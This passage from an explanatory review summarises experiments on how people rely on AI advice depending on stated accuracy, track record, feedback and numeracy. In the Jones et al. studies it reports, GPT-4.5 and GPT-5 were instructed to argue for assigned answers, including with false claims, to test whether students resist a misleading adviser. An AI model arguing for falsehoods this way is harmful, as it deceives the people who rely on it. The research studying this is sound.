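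The results for the 60% adviser are clearer evidence of a mistake in the opposite direction, relying on it too little. A participant who always submitted its guesses would have been right 60% of the time, but those who saw its accuracy were right only 46% of the time. They are unlikely to have misunderstood the accuracy, which was given as both a count and a percentage, but they overrated themselves. On average, they were about 60% confident in their own guesses, but only 37% of those guesses were right. Someone who thinks she is as good as the AI sees no point in switching to its guess.

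### Why did the two experiments disagree?

When people saw a low accuracy figure, they relied less on the game-show adviser than they did with no figure, but more on the hotel program. The form of the number can explain only part of this difference. Participants in the game-show experiment read a count along with the percentage, and adding a count did reduce agreement with the program in Lai and Tan's hotel experiment, but only to about the level with no figure.

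Whether people answer before seeing the advice may matter more. The game-show participants had already guessed when they saw it, so a low accuracy figure gave them a reason to keep their guess. The hotel workers saw the program's answer from the start, so a worker who distrusted the program had no earlier answer of her own to return to and, if she could only guess, no good way to produce one.

The participants' expectations may also have differed. Lai and Tan ran their experiment in 2018, years before most people had used a chatbot, and workers may have expected little from a program that claimed to detect fake reviews. An accuracy of 50% would not have disappointed someone who expected it to do no better than chance. The game-show participants expected 60% from the AI and learned that it had scored 20% or 40%. Neither paper reports repeating one experiment with the other's design to test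 which of these differences matters. True and false accuracy figures may also have had different effects.

### People who overruled a lie detector

Some people resist a model's advice more than its accuracy warrants. In an earlier experiment by Kleinberg and Verschuere, people could overrule or adjust the verdicts of a lie-detection program that was right 69% of the time. Their changes reduced the verdicts' accuracy to chance. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) tested whether information about a program's accuracy and confidence affects this resistance.

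The analysis covered 373 people, who each judged ten written accounts of events such as an operation or a car accident. Half the accounts were truthful and half contained lies. A made-up AI rated each account by placing a marker on a slider that ran from a confident verdict of "lie" to a confident verdict of "truth". Participants then placed their own marker on an identical slider. The AI was 54% accurate for one group and 89% accurate for the other, and participants knew their AI's accuracy.

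Participants rated accounts on a scale from 0 (certain lie) to 100 (certain truth). When the AI called an account a lie, participants with the 54% AI rated it 22 points closer to "truth" than the AI did, and those with the 89% AI rated it 17 points closer. When the AI called an account truthful, participants with the 54% AI rated it 8 points closer to "lie" than the AI did, and those with the 89% AI rated it 3 points closer. Low accuracy thus made people depart from the AI by about five more points in either case. Loconte and colleagues cite earlier studies, including those by Yin and colleagues and He and colleagues, in which people also relied more on a more accurate AI.

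Five points is very little, given that one AI is almost useless and the other is nearly always right. In this experiment, the AI's confidence on a case was unrelated to whether it was right, so only its overall accuracy should have mattered. If the 54% AI calls an account a lie, the account has roughly a 46% chance of being true. A person with no other information should therefore put her marker at about 46, however confident the AI appears. The AI's own markers averaged about 25 for lies and 75 for truths.

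| AI's accuracy and verdict | Position its accuracy justifies | People's average position |
|---|---|---|
| 54%, "lie" | 46 | 47 |
| 54%, "truth" | 54 | 67 |
| 89%, "lie" | 11 | 42 |
| 89%, "truth" | 89 | 72 |

When the 54% AI's verdict changed from "lie" to "truth", a person's marker should have moved by eight points, but it moved by 20. With the 89% AI, it should have moved by 78 points, but it moved by 30. People therefore gave the poor AI too much influence and the good AI far too little. They responded to the accuracy figure in the right direction, as the game-show participants did, but not nearly enough. This calculation assumes that participants used the slider as a scale of probability, which they may not have done. Someone who kept her marker near the middle out of caution would look unresponsive to a good AI. However, caution can't explain why people followed the poor AI too much.

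Loconte and colleagues found that people departed furthest from the AI's most confident accusations, and describe this as incorrect. It was incorrect when the AI was 89% accurate. But 54% accuracy does not justify high confidence, so participants were right to discount the most confident accusations of the AI with that accuracy.

People could also produce this pattern without distrusting confident accusations as such. Suppose someone ignores the AI and always puts her marker at 70, because she tends to believe people. She will be about 65 points away from a very confident accusation and about 25 points away from a hesitant one, while her distance from the AI's "truth" verdicts will vary much less. Loconte and colleagues observed roughly this pattern. Distances grew as accusations became more confident but didn't clearly change for "truth" verdicts. They suggest that people generally assume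 others are honest and are reluctant to accuse someone of lying because of the social consequences. The participants didn't ignore the AI altogether, though, since those with the better AI judged the accounts much better.

Loconte and colleagues used the area under the curve (AUC) to measure how well the markers separated truths from lies. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen true account gets a higher position than a randomly chosen lie, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. People with the 89% AI reached 0.76, while the AI alone reached 0.90. People with the 54% AI reached 0.57 and the AI alone 0.54, a difference that could be due to chance. Overruling the AI therefore made people's judgments worse only with the 89% AI.

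Participants also overrated themselves, even with the good AI. They compared their own performance with the AI's on a scale from 1 (the AI was better) to 10 (they were better). The average rating was 6.5 among those with the 54% AI and 6.0 among those with the 89% AI. Both are above the midpoint of 5.5, so even participants who knew that the AI was right 89% of the time evidently thought, on average, that they were slightly better.

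Two features of the experiment's design limit what it shows about stated accuracy. The 54% AI gave worse verdicts, so anyone with some ability to spot lies would have disagreed with it more often even without knowing its accuracy. Loconte and colleagues also excluded 52 people who couldn't pick out the AI's accuracy from six options at the end. This is a sensible attention check, but it removes the people most likely to have misread or forgotten the figure, so the experiment mainly shows how people use an accuracy figure they remember.

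### A warning without a number

Many real systems come with a general warning instead of an accuracy figure. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments on advice that came with such a warning. Participants controlled a simulated armed drone. They saw eight photographs of targets, each marked as an ally or an enemy and shown for less than a second. One of the photographs then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to remember whether it showed an ally or an enemy and decide whether to fire.

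A robot then gave its opinion, and participants had two chances to change their minds. They knew that the robot had limited abilities and could be wrong. In fact, its advice was random. According to Murray's university news release, *Study Shows People Place Too Much Trust in AI*, participants changed their decision about two-thirds of the time when the robot disagreed. Their first choices were right about 70% of the time and their final choices about 50%. When the robot agreed, they nearly always kept their choice and became more confident in it.

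Unlike following a 50% program on hotel reviews, following the robot made people less accurate. A person who is right 70% of the time and switches whenever a random adviser disagrees will be right on only 30% of those occasions. But the reported drop, from 70% to 50%, is larger than expected. If the robot disagreed half the time and people gave up right and wrong choices equally readily, switching on two-thirds of disagreements would have reduced their accuracy to about 57%. The larger drop suggests that the robot disagreed more often than it agreed, or that people were more willing to give up right choices than wrong ones. The release rounds its figures, which could also account for some of the gap.

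The stakes were only simulated, but participants saw pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction that a drone strike causes before they started. Their answers in interviews and surveys afterwards suggested that they had cared about getting the decisions right. Carelessness is therefore a less likely explanation here than it is for online workers with two cents at stake.

Holbrook and colleagues varied the robot but not the warning. In their first experiment, a robot in the room had no more influence than one on a screen. In the second, people trusted the most humanlike version modestly more than the least humanlike. Murray reports that even robots that looked nothing like people changed participants' minds about two-thirds of the time. This figure doesn't show whether the warning reduced reliance, because people might have changed their minds even more often without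 it.

It is also unclear how far the participants misjudged the evidence they had, since the warning gave no error rate. Someone who is right on 70% of targets would do better by switching to the robot's answer if the robot is right more than 70% of the time, and the warning did not rule that out. The robot also gave its own observations, such as that it thought the image had an ally symbol, and a person who has seen eight photographs flash past has good reason to listen to another observer. Its later comments, such as "Thank you for changing your mind", may have added some social pressure.

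An accuracy figure would have helped these participants much more than it could help the hotel workers, because they could rely on their own memory instead. Anyone who read and understood that the robot was right half the time should have kept their first choice every time. Experience could have taught them this too, but they never learned whether their final choices were correct.

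## Do people stop relying on a model that keeps getting things wrong?

People usually rely on a model less when they find out it has made mistakes, but often they don't reduce their reliance enough. The drone operators had no way to find out. Participants in two recent sets of experiments also lacked this information, and they kept following AI advice that was almost always wrong.

### Giving up on a good algorithm

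Early research suggested that people abandon algorithms too readily. According to *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024), Dietvorst and colleagues coined the term "algorithm aversion" in 2015 for people's reluctance to use algorithmic advice, even when it is better than human judgment. They found that people stopped trusting an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, although it predicted better than people did. Liang, Sloane and colleagues (2022) point out in *Adapting to the algorithm* that always following the algorithm would have been the best policy.

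People probably lose trust in a model after an error partly because they expect too much of it. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) summarises earlier findings that people often assume algorithms are nearly perfect and quickly lose trust in them after even a minor error. A single mistake disproves the belief that a program is never wrong, but it shouldn't surprise anyone who expected the program to be right 80% of the time.

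Seeing the right answers can even make people's decisions worse. Liang and colleagues describe a 1986 experiment by Arkes and colleagues in which participants read students' grades and judged who had made the honours roll. Participants were given a simple rule, saying yes to anyone with two or more As, that was right 70% of the time. Some read that most people can't beat 70% and that those who try do a lot worse. Most participants departed from the rule anyway and scored lower than it would have. They departed from it more when they were shown the right answers, perhaps because each failure of the rule looked like a chance to do better.

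These findings all concern algorithms that people should have kept using. If a few errors put people off a good algorithm, one might expect them to drop a bad one even faster.

### When people have both a stated accuracy and a track record

*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) tested whether an accuracy figure still matters once people have seen the model perform. Online workers predicted whether speed daters would want to see their dates again, based on details such as how attractive and intelligent the daters had found them. The workers answered, saw the model's prediction, and could then change their answer. After 20 of the 40 cases, they saw their own accuracy so far and the model's.

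In the first experiment, with 1,994 workers, the model was right on 80% of the first 20 cases. Some workers had read that its accuracy was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%, and others had read no figure. All the figures were true, because the researchers had built four models that reached these accuracies on a larger dataset but made identical predictions on the 40 cases. Before the feedback screen, workers followed the model more if they had read 90% or 95% than if they had read 60%, 70% or nothing. Unlike Lai and Tan's workers, those who read a low figure did not follow the model significantly more than those who read none. These workers, like the game-show participants, gave their own answers before seeing the model's, which fits the idea that answering first makes a low figure easier to act on.

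After workers saw the feedback screen, the stated accuracy had much less influence on them. It accounted for 1.4% of the variation in how often they switched to the model's answer, down from about 6%.

In the second experiment, with 757 workers, one model was right on only 11 of the first 20 cases. Workers had read that it was either 60% or 90% accurate. Those who had read 90% followed it more at first, but the difference disappeared after the feedback. This was sensible, because a model that is right 90% of the time would get 11 or fewer of 20 cases right less than once in 10,000 attempts. The 90% figure plainly didn't apply to these cases.

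In a third experiment, with 1,042 workers, the model was right on 55%, 80% or 100% of cases in the first half, but everyone saw the same predictions in the second half. The first-half record affected how often workers followed the model later, whether its stated accuracy was 50% or 90%. Stated accuracy also had an effect, even after a record of 55%. Yin and colleagues suspect they could detect this effect here because 50% and 90% are further apart than the 60% and 90% they had used before.

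The workers also seem to have rightly compared the model's accuracy with their own. In an exploratory analysis of the first two experiments, workers tended to trust the model more if its record was better than theirs, except when it had fallen far short of its stated accuracy. But the feedback screen made the comparison easy by scoring workers and model on the same 20 cases and showing the results together. Few people get such a summary when they use a model in everyday life.

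### Four wrong answers in a row

Jones and colleagues gave people a much worse model and left them to keep track of its errors. In one of their questions, a sourdough starter doubles in size every day, and students have to choose whether it was half its day 10 size on day 5 or day 9. The answer is day 9. Before discussing any of the questions, students got 49% right, about what they would have got by guessing.

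The assistant was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which the researchers instructed to argue for an assigned answer as effectively as possible, using false claims if necessary. Students knew only that they would talk to "an advisor" who "may not always be correct". The assistant was right in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it disagreed with every student, and the researchers recorded how many adopted its answer.

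Students had felt sure of their answers to the first four questions, two of which they had got right and two wrong. An assistant that was always wrong therefore gave a different answer from the student's only when the student was right. By the fifth conversation, students who had seen the corrections had disagreed with it twice and been right both times. They had good reason to keep their own answer, because if an adviser is always wrong on two-option questions, the option it doesn't choose is the right one.

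The table shows how many people adopted the assistant's answer at the end of the first three experiments, which had 123, 128 and 420 students.

| Final question | Did students see the right answers? | Assistant had always been right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student unsure (experiment 1) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Student unsure (experiment 2) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
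| Student sure and correct (experiment 3) | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Student sure and correct (experiment 3) | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| As above, with a one-line hint instead of a conversation | Yes | 25% | not tested | 6% |
| As above, with a one-line hint instead of a conversation | No | 19% | not tested | 16% |

Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance, so the 61% in the first row is a smaller effect than it looks. The student had little confidence on the final question in that experiment, 21% on average, and people who are nearly guessing may change their minds for no particular reason. Still, 61% is significantly higher than 40%, and it came after four errors out of four.

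Misreading a probability can't explain why these students followed the assistant. They had noticed its errors, and on scales from 1 to 7 they rated its reliability at 2.5 on average and how often it was wrong at 5.6. Over the first four conversations, the share of disagreements in which they gave way fell from 56% to 35%. But most gave way again when they reached a question they couldn't answer.

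Giving way to the assistant made little difference to the students' scores, because the researchers had it argue for the right answer in half of the final conversations. Across all groups in the first experiment, accuracy on the final question was 51% before the conversation and 47% after it. But the students didn't know the researchers had done this, and on the evidence they had, following an assistant that had always been wrong was a mistake. Following the one that had been right half the time was much less clearly a mistake, because the students' own first answers to the same four questions had also been right half the time, so they had no reason to trust either more.

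Without the corrections, the assistant's track record made no difference to what students did on the final question. They were partly aware of it. In the second experiment, they judged that the always-right assistant had been wrong less often than the other two. During the first four conversations, when they felt sure of their answers, they gave way in 53% of disagreements with the always-wrong assistant and 83% of disagreements with the always-right one. So students could resist a false claim about something they thought they knew, but they did not conclude that the assistant was a bad source, and they believed it when the next question was hard.

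The third experiment provides the strongest evidence that the corrections were responsible, because the researchers randomly chose which students saw them. It was also a harder test for the assistant, which had to talk students out of a correct answer they were, on average, 95% confident in. Among students who saw corrections, the assistant that had always been wrong persuaded 21%, while the one that had always been right persuaded 67%. Among students who didn't, the figures were 48% and 38%. That difference could easily be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that people prefer an assistant that is always wrong.

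Corrections also made students easier to mislead when the assistant had a good record. Of those who had seen that it was right four times, 67% gave up a correct answer on its advice, compared with 38% of those who hadn't. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI tends to start high and that people lose it rather than gain it. This fits the first two experiments, where the share could hardly rise much above 90%. In the third, it had more room to rise, and a record of success seems to have increased reliance a good deal.

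Some students saw only a one-line hint saying which answer was correct, with no argument for it. They followed the hint far less often than other students followed the assistant in conversation, but a record of errors reduced their reliance too. The assistant's arguments apparently made its answers more convincing without stopping people from learning that it was unreliable.

### Human advisers and AI advisers

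In a fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues compared the AI, now GPT-5, with human advisers. They recruited 386 American adults online, some of whom advised the others. Everyone who received advice saw the right answers. Before the final question, each adviser had been right either every time or half the time. Participants weren't told whether their adviser was a person or the AI, but 94% of those with the AI recognised it.

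Participants ended up agreeing with the AI in 83% of conversations and with the human advisers in 65%. They already agreed with the AI more often in the first conversation, before either kind of adviser had a track record. On the final question, 90% adopted the AI's answer if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

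The human advisers were ordinary participants, so the comparison doesn't show that people trust machines more than human experts. The advisers had to defend an assigned answer, which about half the time was the opposite of the one they had given themselves. Their messages were about a quarter as long as the AI's. Even when defending the right answer, they made false claims in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the AI. One said that Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall. People may give an adviser little credit for a right answer backed by an argument like that.

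In the first three experiments, students rated their own expertise in physics, logic and probability, which allowed a rough check on whether knowledge protects people. Those who claimed more expertise answered more questions correctly at the start, but they were no better at resisting the assistant.

The percentages in these experiments don't estimate how often people follow bad advice in daily life. Real assistants aren't designed to disagree with their users, and they are seldom wrong five times out of five. Participants also earned nothing for correct answers.

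### Film questions that the AI got wrong

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, the researchers behind *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Participants typed an answer or declined to give one. Some could also consult Step 3.5 Flash, a language model that got such questions wrong almost without exception. (Better-known models answered most of them correctly more often, so the results say nothing about how accurate AI is in general.)

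Participants had almost no way to know that this model was poor. The paper reports no accuracy figure and no feedback on answers, and participants never saw the model's name. They could check its answers only against their memory of the films. The students who saw no corrections were in a similar position, but those students had read that their adviser might be wrong.

In the first study, participants without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and those who could consult it declined 6%. The AI tool had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the study with answers the model had given earlier. This time the figures were 44% and 3%.

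The other three studies also tested whether money would make people more careful. Participants in the paid groups gained ten cents for each right answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one, and lost nothing for declining. In the last study, the AI's answer appeared automatically.

| Study | Paid for accuracy? | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
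| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Many participants must have used the AI in place of answers that they knew or could have guessed, because the share of correct answers fell by more than half in every unpaid group. It wouldn't have fallen if they had consulted the AI only when they would otherwise have declined to answer.

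The unpaid participants seem to have copied the AI most of the time. The AI had 18 stored answers, three for each question. One said the turtle was green, which the researchers accepted as correct, and another described a football team's white and red uniform as white with blue trim, which was half right. Someone who copied every answer would have scored between 6% and 11%, depending on how the researchers marked the uniform. The unpaid groups with AI scored between 7% and 11%.

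Participants were also far more confident with AI. In the second study, the only one that measured confidence, the average on a scale from 0 to 100 was 30 without AI and 76 with it. Among paid participants, the averages were 38 and 74.

Payment reduced people's use of the AI somewhat. In the second study, participants who could ask for its answer did so on average for 5.4 of the six questions when unpaid and 4.9 when paid. In the third, the averages were 5.3 and 4.5. Among people with AI, payment raised the share of correct answers by five to seven percentage points. In the last two studies, which repeated the payment rule with every question, payment also made them decline to answer more often, though still much less often than people without AI.

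Under this payment rule, answering is worthwhile only if the answer is more likely to be right than wrong. In the third study, the results imply that the average paid participant lost about 3 cents over the six questions without AI and about 36 cents with it. Someone who is 74% confident in an answer should give it, so the participants' mistake was believing the AI, which they had seen little to contradict. Marcoccia and colleagues therefore show how easily a fluent wrong answer convinces people who have little evidence against its source, but they don't show that people disregard such evidence.

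### People who knew when to ignore the advice

People can handle an imperfect model much better than this. Liang and colleagues had students judge whether mammograms showed cancer, or whether a cloud of dots was drifting left or right. Some images were easy to judge and others almost impossible. A computer aid was right 70% of the time on both the easy and the hard ones. The students knew this because the instructions gave the figure more than once. They earned up to five Australian dollars, depending on how well they did.

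The best strategy was to ignore the aid on easy images, where its advice was poor, and follow it on hard images, where its advice was good. In the first two experiments, with 55 and 32 students, participants judged about 90% of the easy images correctly, which required overruling many of the aid's errors. On hard images, they followed the aid too little. They got about 60% right when it gave a recommendation, but would have got 70% right by always accepting it.

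In the next experiment, 162 students judged only the moving dots and had to press a key and wait a second for the recommendation. They asked for it on about 8% of easy images. On hard images, they asked 40% of the time if they had practised on hard ones and 30% of the time if they had practised only on easy ones. Students who practised on hard images got 53% of them right, and discovering how poorly they did apparently led them to ask for the recommendation more often.

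These figures suggest, as a rough estimate, that the students got about half of the possible benefit from the aid. Someone who gets 95% of easy images and 53% of hard ones right will average 74%, and always using the aid on the hard images would raise this to about 82%. The students averaged 78%. They lost most of the other half by trusting themselves too much on the hard images, and very little by trusting the aid on the easy ones.

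Other studies have found that people adjust their reliance to an adviser's quality. Yin and colleagues describe a simulated factory in which users worked with a system for spotting faulty items and learned how well it had done. Their trust settled at a level that reflected the system's accuracy, and its failures affected their trust more than its successes did. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment by Douneva and colleagues in which people disregarded recommendations that they knew came from a coin flip. Lai and Tan's workers did not disregard a program described as 50% accurate, perhaps because, unlike a coin, it seemed to have analysed the reviews.

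### What explains the difference?

Whether people stop relying on a model that keeps getting things wrong depends partly on feedback. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, the questions, the assistant and the kind of student were the same with and without feedback, but only students who saw the right answers became less willing to follow the assistant that was always wrong. But people don't always need continuous feedback. In a study by Liang and colleagues, students who got a summary of their results after each block of images asked for the aid's advice no more or less often overall than those who didn't. All of the students already knew the aid's accuracy from the instructions and had learned in practice how well they did on the easy images.

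Whether people have a good answer of their own matters just as much. After four errors, the always-wrong assistant persuaded 61% of unsure students and 21% of those who were sure and correct. The students in the dot experiments ignored their aid on the images they could see clearly. Like the hotel workers, people who can only guess may feel they have no answer of their own to use instead of a poor adviser's.

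How well people can judge an adviser's reliability without feedback depends on the type of question. Jones and colleagues discuss an older study by Yaniv and Kleinberger in which people estimated the years of historical events and learned to tell good advisers from bad ones without ever seeing the right answers. An adviser who dates the US Constitution to 1450 is obviously unreliable. When a question has only two options, a wrong answer can look as plausible as the right one, and a conversation gives the assistant a chance to explain away anything odd. Open questions about obscure films have the same problem. If the question is what colour a turtle is, for example, "yellow" is no more suspicious an answer than "brown".

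The results on paying people for correct answers seem to conflict. Yin and colleagues offered some workers ten cents for each correct prediction, up to four dollars on top of a flat $1.50, and found no effect on how often they followed the model. Marcoccia and colleagues also offered ten cents a question, but found an effect. Their participants could lose money as well as gain it, which may have made them more cautious. The models also differed in accuracy. Marcoccia and colleagues' AI was nearly always wrong, so extra effort mostly led people away from it. Thinking harder about a film may bring back a memory that contradicts the AI. Yin and colleagues' speed-dating model was right 80% of the time, so extra effort would often have led workers to agree with it. Jones and colleagues offered no money for right answers, so it is unknown whether their students would have followed a discredited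 assistant as often if doing so had cost them money.

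## Do people who are better with numbers rely less on poor models?

People with better maths skills may be quicker to reject a recommendation when the model's stated confidence in it is low, but the evidence for this is weak. In other experiments, people with higher numeracy variously relied on a model more than, less than, or about as much as others did.

A poor model here is one that is less accurate than the person using it, and a good model is one that is more accurate. If people follow poor models because they misread accuracy figures, those who read such figures well should follow poor models less. They should also follow good models more, because someone who understands that a model is right 90% of the time has a better reason to switch to its answer. Both predictions need checking because numerate people might avoid poor models for another reason, such as trusting their own judgment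 more. The table shows how more numerate people should differ from less numerate people under three explanations.

| If more numerate people... | Poor model, accuracy shown | Good model, accuracy shown | Either model, accuracy hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| understand accuracy figures better | they rely on it less | they rely on it more | no difference |
| trust their own judgment more | less | less | less |
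| trust algorithms more | more | more | more |

An experiment with only one model usually can't separate the possible explanations, and more than one could be true at once. For example, if numerate people relied less on a poor model, they might have understood its accuracy figure or just been sure of themselves.

### Maths skills and low-confidence advice

In *Misplaced Trust*, Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020) gave 175 adults eight questions about maths, three about logic and 11 about machine learning, in which programs learn from examples. The maths questions covered probability, averages, false positives and several more advanced topics, so the test was broader than the usual numeracy tests. The 83 people who got more than half of the maths and logic questions right formed the high-maths group, and the other 92 formed the low-maths group.

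Participants then did two tasks with photographs. In one they distinguished two similar animals, such as a leopard and a jaguar, and in the other they said which of two photographs showed more people. They answered a quarter of the questions without advice. For the rest, they saw a program's recommendation, sometimes with four short videos about how the program worked, what data it had learned from, how accurate it was on similar images and what it had calculated for the current image.

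When people saw the recommendation, they agreed with it on 84.4% of the animal questions and 77.5% of the crowd questions. When it was hidden, they agreed with it about half the time. Seeing the recommendation therefore seems to have changed their answers on roughly 68% of the animal questions and 55% of the crowd questions where they would otherwise have disagreed with it.

Half of the recommendations were wrong, because the researchers had selected the questions that way. The table shows how often people were right.

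| Task | Without advice | With right advice | With wrong advice | Average with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 59% | 91% | 22% | 56% |
| Crowds | 72% | 90% | 35% | 63% |

Wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 36 percentage points in both tasks. Following the program did the most harm overall on the crowd questions, which people could judge fairly well by themselves.

But these people weren't necessarily wrong to follow the program. The videos gave its accuracy as between 72% and 93%, depending on the type of image, and it had done that well on larger sets of images. Someone who gets 59% of the animals right should follow a program she believes is right at least 72% of the time. Participants got no feedback showing that half of the program's recommendations in this experiment were wrong. They also earned nothing for correct answers, so they had little reason to study each photograph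 closely.

In a quarter of the questions, people had better grounds for doubt because the recommendation was wrong and something about the case looked odd. In the animal task, the program had assigned very low and nearly equal probabilities to both animals, which people could see if they watched the video about that prediction. In the crowd task, at least one of the photographs was dark, blurry or otherwise flawed. People rejected 28% of these odd recommendations in the animal task, compared with 15% of the wrong ones that looked normal. In the crowd task, they rejected 41% of the odd ones and 30% of the wrong ones that looked normal.

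Suresh and colleagues also split the low-maths and high-maths groups by knowledge of machine learning, making five groups in total. In the animal task, both low-maths groups tended to agree more with a low-confidence recommendation after watching the video about it, while all three high-maths groups tended to agree less. This is consistent with the low-maths groups not recognising the probabilities as a warning. Suppose the program gave a leopard 3% and a jaguar 2%. A person might notice only that "leopard" had the bigger number, which seems to support the recommendation, and miss that 3% is very low confidence.

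The crowd task fitted this pattern less well. The low-maths groups again agreed more after watching the video, but so did one of the high-maths groups. The video showed the program's two crowd counts instead of probabilities, so the task was a weaker test of whether people could recognise low confidence.

Only two of the ten comparisons across the two tasks were statistically significant, and neither would remain so after a standard correction for multiple comparisons. Each person saw only three odd recommendations per task. Some participants also chose whether to watch, and those who did may have differed from those who didn't. The pattern is a reason to run a better experiment, but it is weak evidence by itself.

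Another comparison suggests that maths mattered. Among people with a medium knowledge of machine learning, those with high maths scores did significantly better on questions with wrong advice than those with low scores when everyone had to watch all the videos. There was no significant difference when they saw only the recommendation. The five groups were about equally good at the tasks without advice, so greater knowledge of animals or crowds probably doesn't explain why the high-maths people were better at resisting wrong advice. The first explanation in the table predicts this pattern, in which the gap appears only when people receive information about the program.

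However, the videos contained much more than numbers, and Suresh and colleagues did not measure general mental ability, which overlaps heavily with numeracy. They also compared the groups only on wrong advice. People who overrule a program more often, for whatever reason, will do better when it is wrong. The researchers would have needed to compare the groups on right advice too to tell whether those who did better had understood the videos better.

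High maths scores did not fully protect people either. Agreement with the recommendations rose significantly in all five groups when people saw them, including the group of 19 people who scored highly on both maths and machine learning. However, this group resisted wrong advice significantly better than three of the other four groups.

### Does it help to explain what 75% means?

A more direct test of whether people misread accuracy figures is to make a figure easier to understand and see whether they use it differently. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) tried this with 281 online workers, who decided whether to approve ten loan applications. The workers saw 12 facts about each applicant, such as income and credit history. They made a decision, saw an AI system's recommendation and then made a final decision. They earned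 ten pence for each correct final decision.

One group saw only the recommendations. Another also read that the system was 75% accurate. A third read the same figure with an analogy: the system was about as reliable as a five-day weather forecast, the AstraZeneca Covid-19 vaccine or the punctuality of French trains.

Neither the figure nor the analogies significantly affected how often people agreed with the system or switched to its answer. However, the analogies made people's decisions significantly less accurate. Workers who read an analogy got 48% of the loans right, compared with 55% for those who read only the figure and 54% for those who read neither.

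He and colleagues suggest that the analogies reminded people that the system could be wrong, so they followed fewer of its recommendations. That is possible, but the analogy group's reliance wasn't significantly lower, so the cause of its worse decisions remains unclear. An analogy can also mislead someone who is wrong about the thing it refers to. One worker thought weather forecasts were wrong most of the time and found it ironic that anyone would compare them to a system with 75% accuracy.

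Numeracy made no detectable difference either. He et al. expected the effect of analogies on reliance to depend on people's numeracy, but found no evidence that it did. Among the 102 workers who read an analogy, numeracy correlated at −.02 with agreement and .07 with switching. The table compares the most numerate quarter of all the workers with the middle half and the least numerate quarter. None of the differences was statistically significant.

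| Self-rated numeracy | Agreed with the system | Switched when they disagreed | Right final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest quarter | 69% | 39% | 50% |
| Middle half | 69% | 44% | 52% |
| Lowest quarter | 71% | 41% | 55% |

He and colleagues say that people with higher numeracy tended to rely less on the system, but their table of results doesn't support this. Agreement varied by only two percentage points across the groups, and the middle group switched most often.

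A second experiment with 248 new workers gave everyone all three analogies, each with a different set of four loans. The workers were far less familiar with French trains (an average rating of 1.7 out of 6) than with weather forecasts (5.1) or the vaccine (4.7). Yet they relied on the system about equally with each analogy, which suggests that the analogies had little influence on them. Numeracy again did not correlate significantly with reliance (−.04 for agreement and −.05 for switching). Because everyone read analogies, this experiment couldn't test whether analogies really make decisions worse.

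He and colleagues conclude that people failed to use the system well because they overestimated their own skill, not because they misunderstood its accuracy. Overconfidence is plausible, since the system was right on seven of the ten loans in the first experiment, and workers who always followed it would have got 70% right instead of the 52% they averaged. In a small pilot study, people who judged the loans without advice got only 43% right. But the researchers did not test whether workers understood the 75% figure or ask how many loans they thought they could judge correctly. Fourteen workers said the percentage was clear enough without an analogy, but people don't always realize when they have misunderstood a number.

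The numeracy result has a similar weakness, because the workers rated their own skill with numbers. Self-ratings correlate only moderately with scores on numeracy tests, so any real link between tested numeracy and reliance would look weaker in these data. Suresh and colleagues found an extreme case of this problem with machine learning, where more of the self-described experts came from the lowest-scoring of three groups than from either of the others.

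These experiments also concern people who relied too little on a good model. If numeracy helps people use accuracy figures, the more numerate workers should have followed the system more. They didn't, which is modest evidence against the idea that misreading is the main problem. It is weaker evidence about what they would have done with a system less accurate than they were.

### Two results that point in opposite directions

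Other researchers have found a link between tested numeracy and reliance, but they disagree about its direction. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked 202 people to estimate a person's weight from a photograph. Everyone then received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was only one pound too low. Some read that it came from an algorithm, and others that it was the average estimate of people in an earlier study. Participants could then revise their estimates. The researchers measured reliance with this formula:

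weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If someone first guesses 143 pounds, is advised that the answer is 163, and then changes her guess to 153, she has moved halfway to the advice, so her weight on advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that she adopted it completely.

Participants gave an average weight of 0.45 to advice from the algorithm and 0.30 to the same advice from people. They then took an 11-question numeracy test. Those who scored higher had given more weight to the algorithm's advice, with a correlation of .21. The correlation for advice from people was −.12, which was not statistically significant. The two correlations differed significantly, so numerate participants weren't just more open to advice in general.

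Participants were told that the algorithm had calculated its advice from other people's estimates, and that the advice from people was also an average of many guesses. Knowing that many guesses combined are usually more accurate than a single guess may therefore not explain why numerate participants preferred the algorithm. They may simply have a higher opinion of algorithms, in which case they could be *more* likely to follow a poor one when they have no evidence against it.

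The link is also small. A correlation of .21 accounts for about 4% of the variation in how much weight people gave the advice. The correlation is based on only one estimate per person. The researchers also tested whether age, confidence and task difficulty were related to reliance, and testing several factors makes it more likely that one will look significant by chance.

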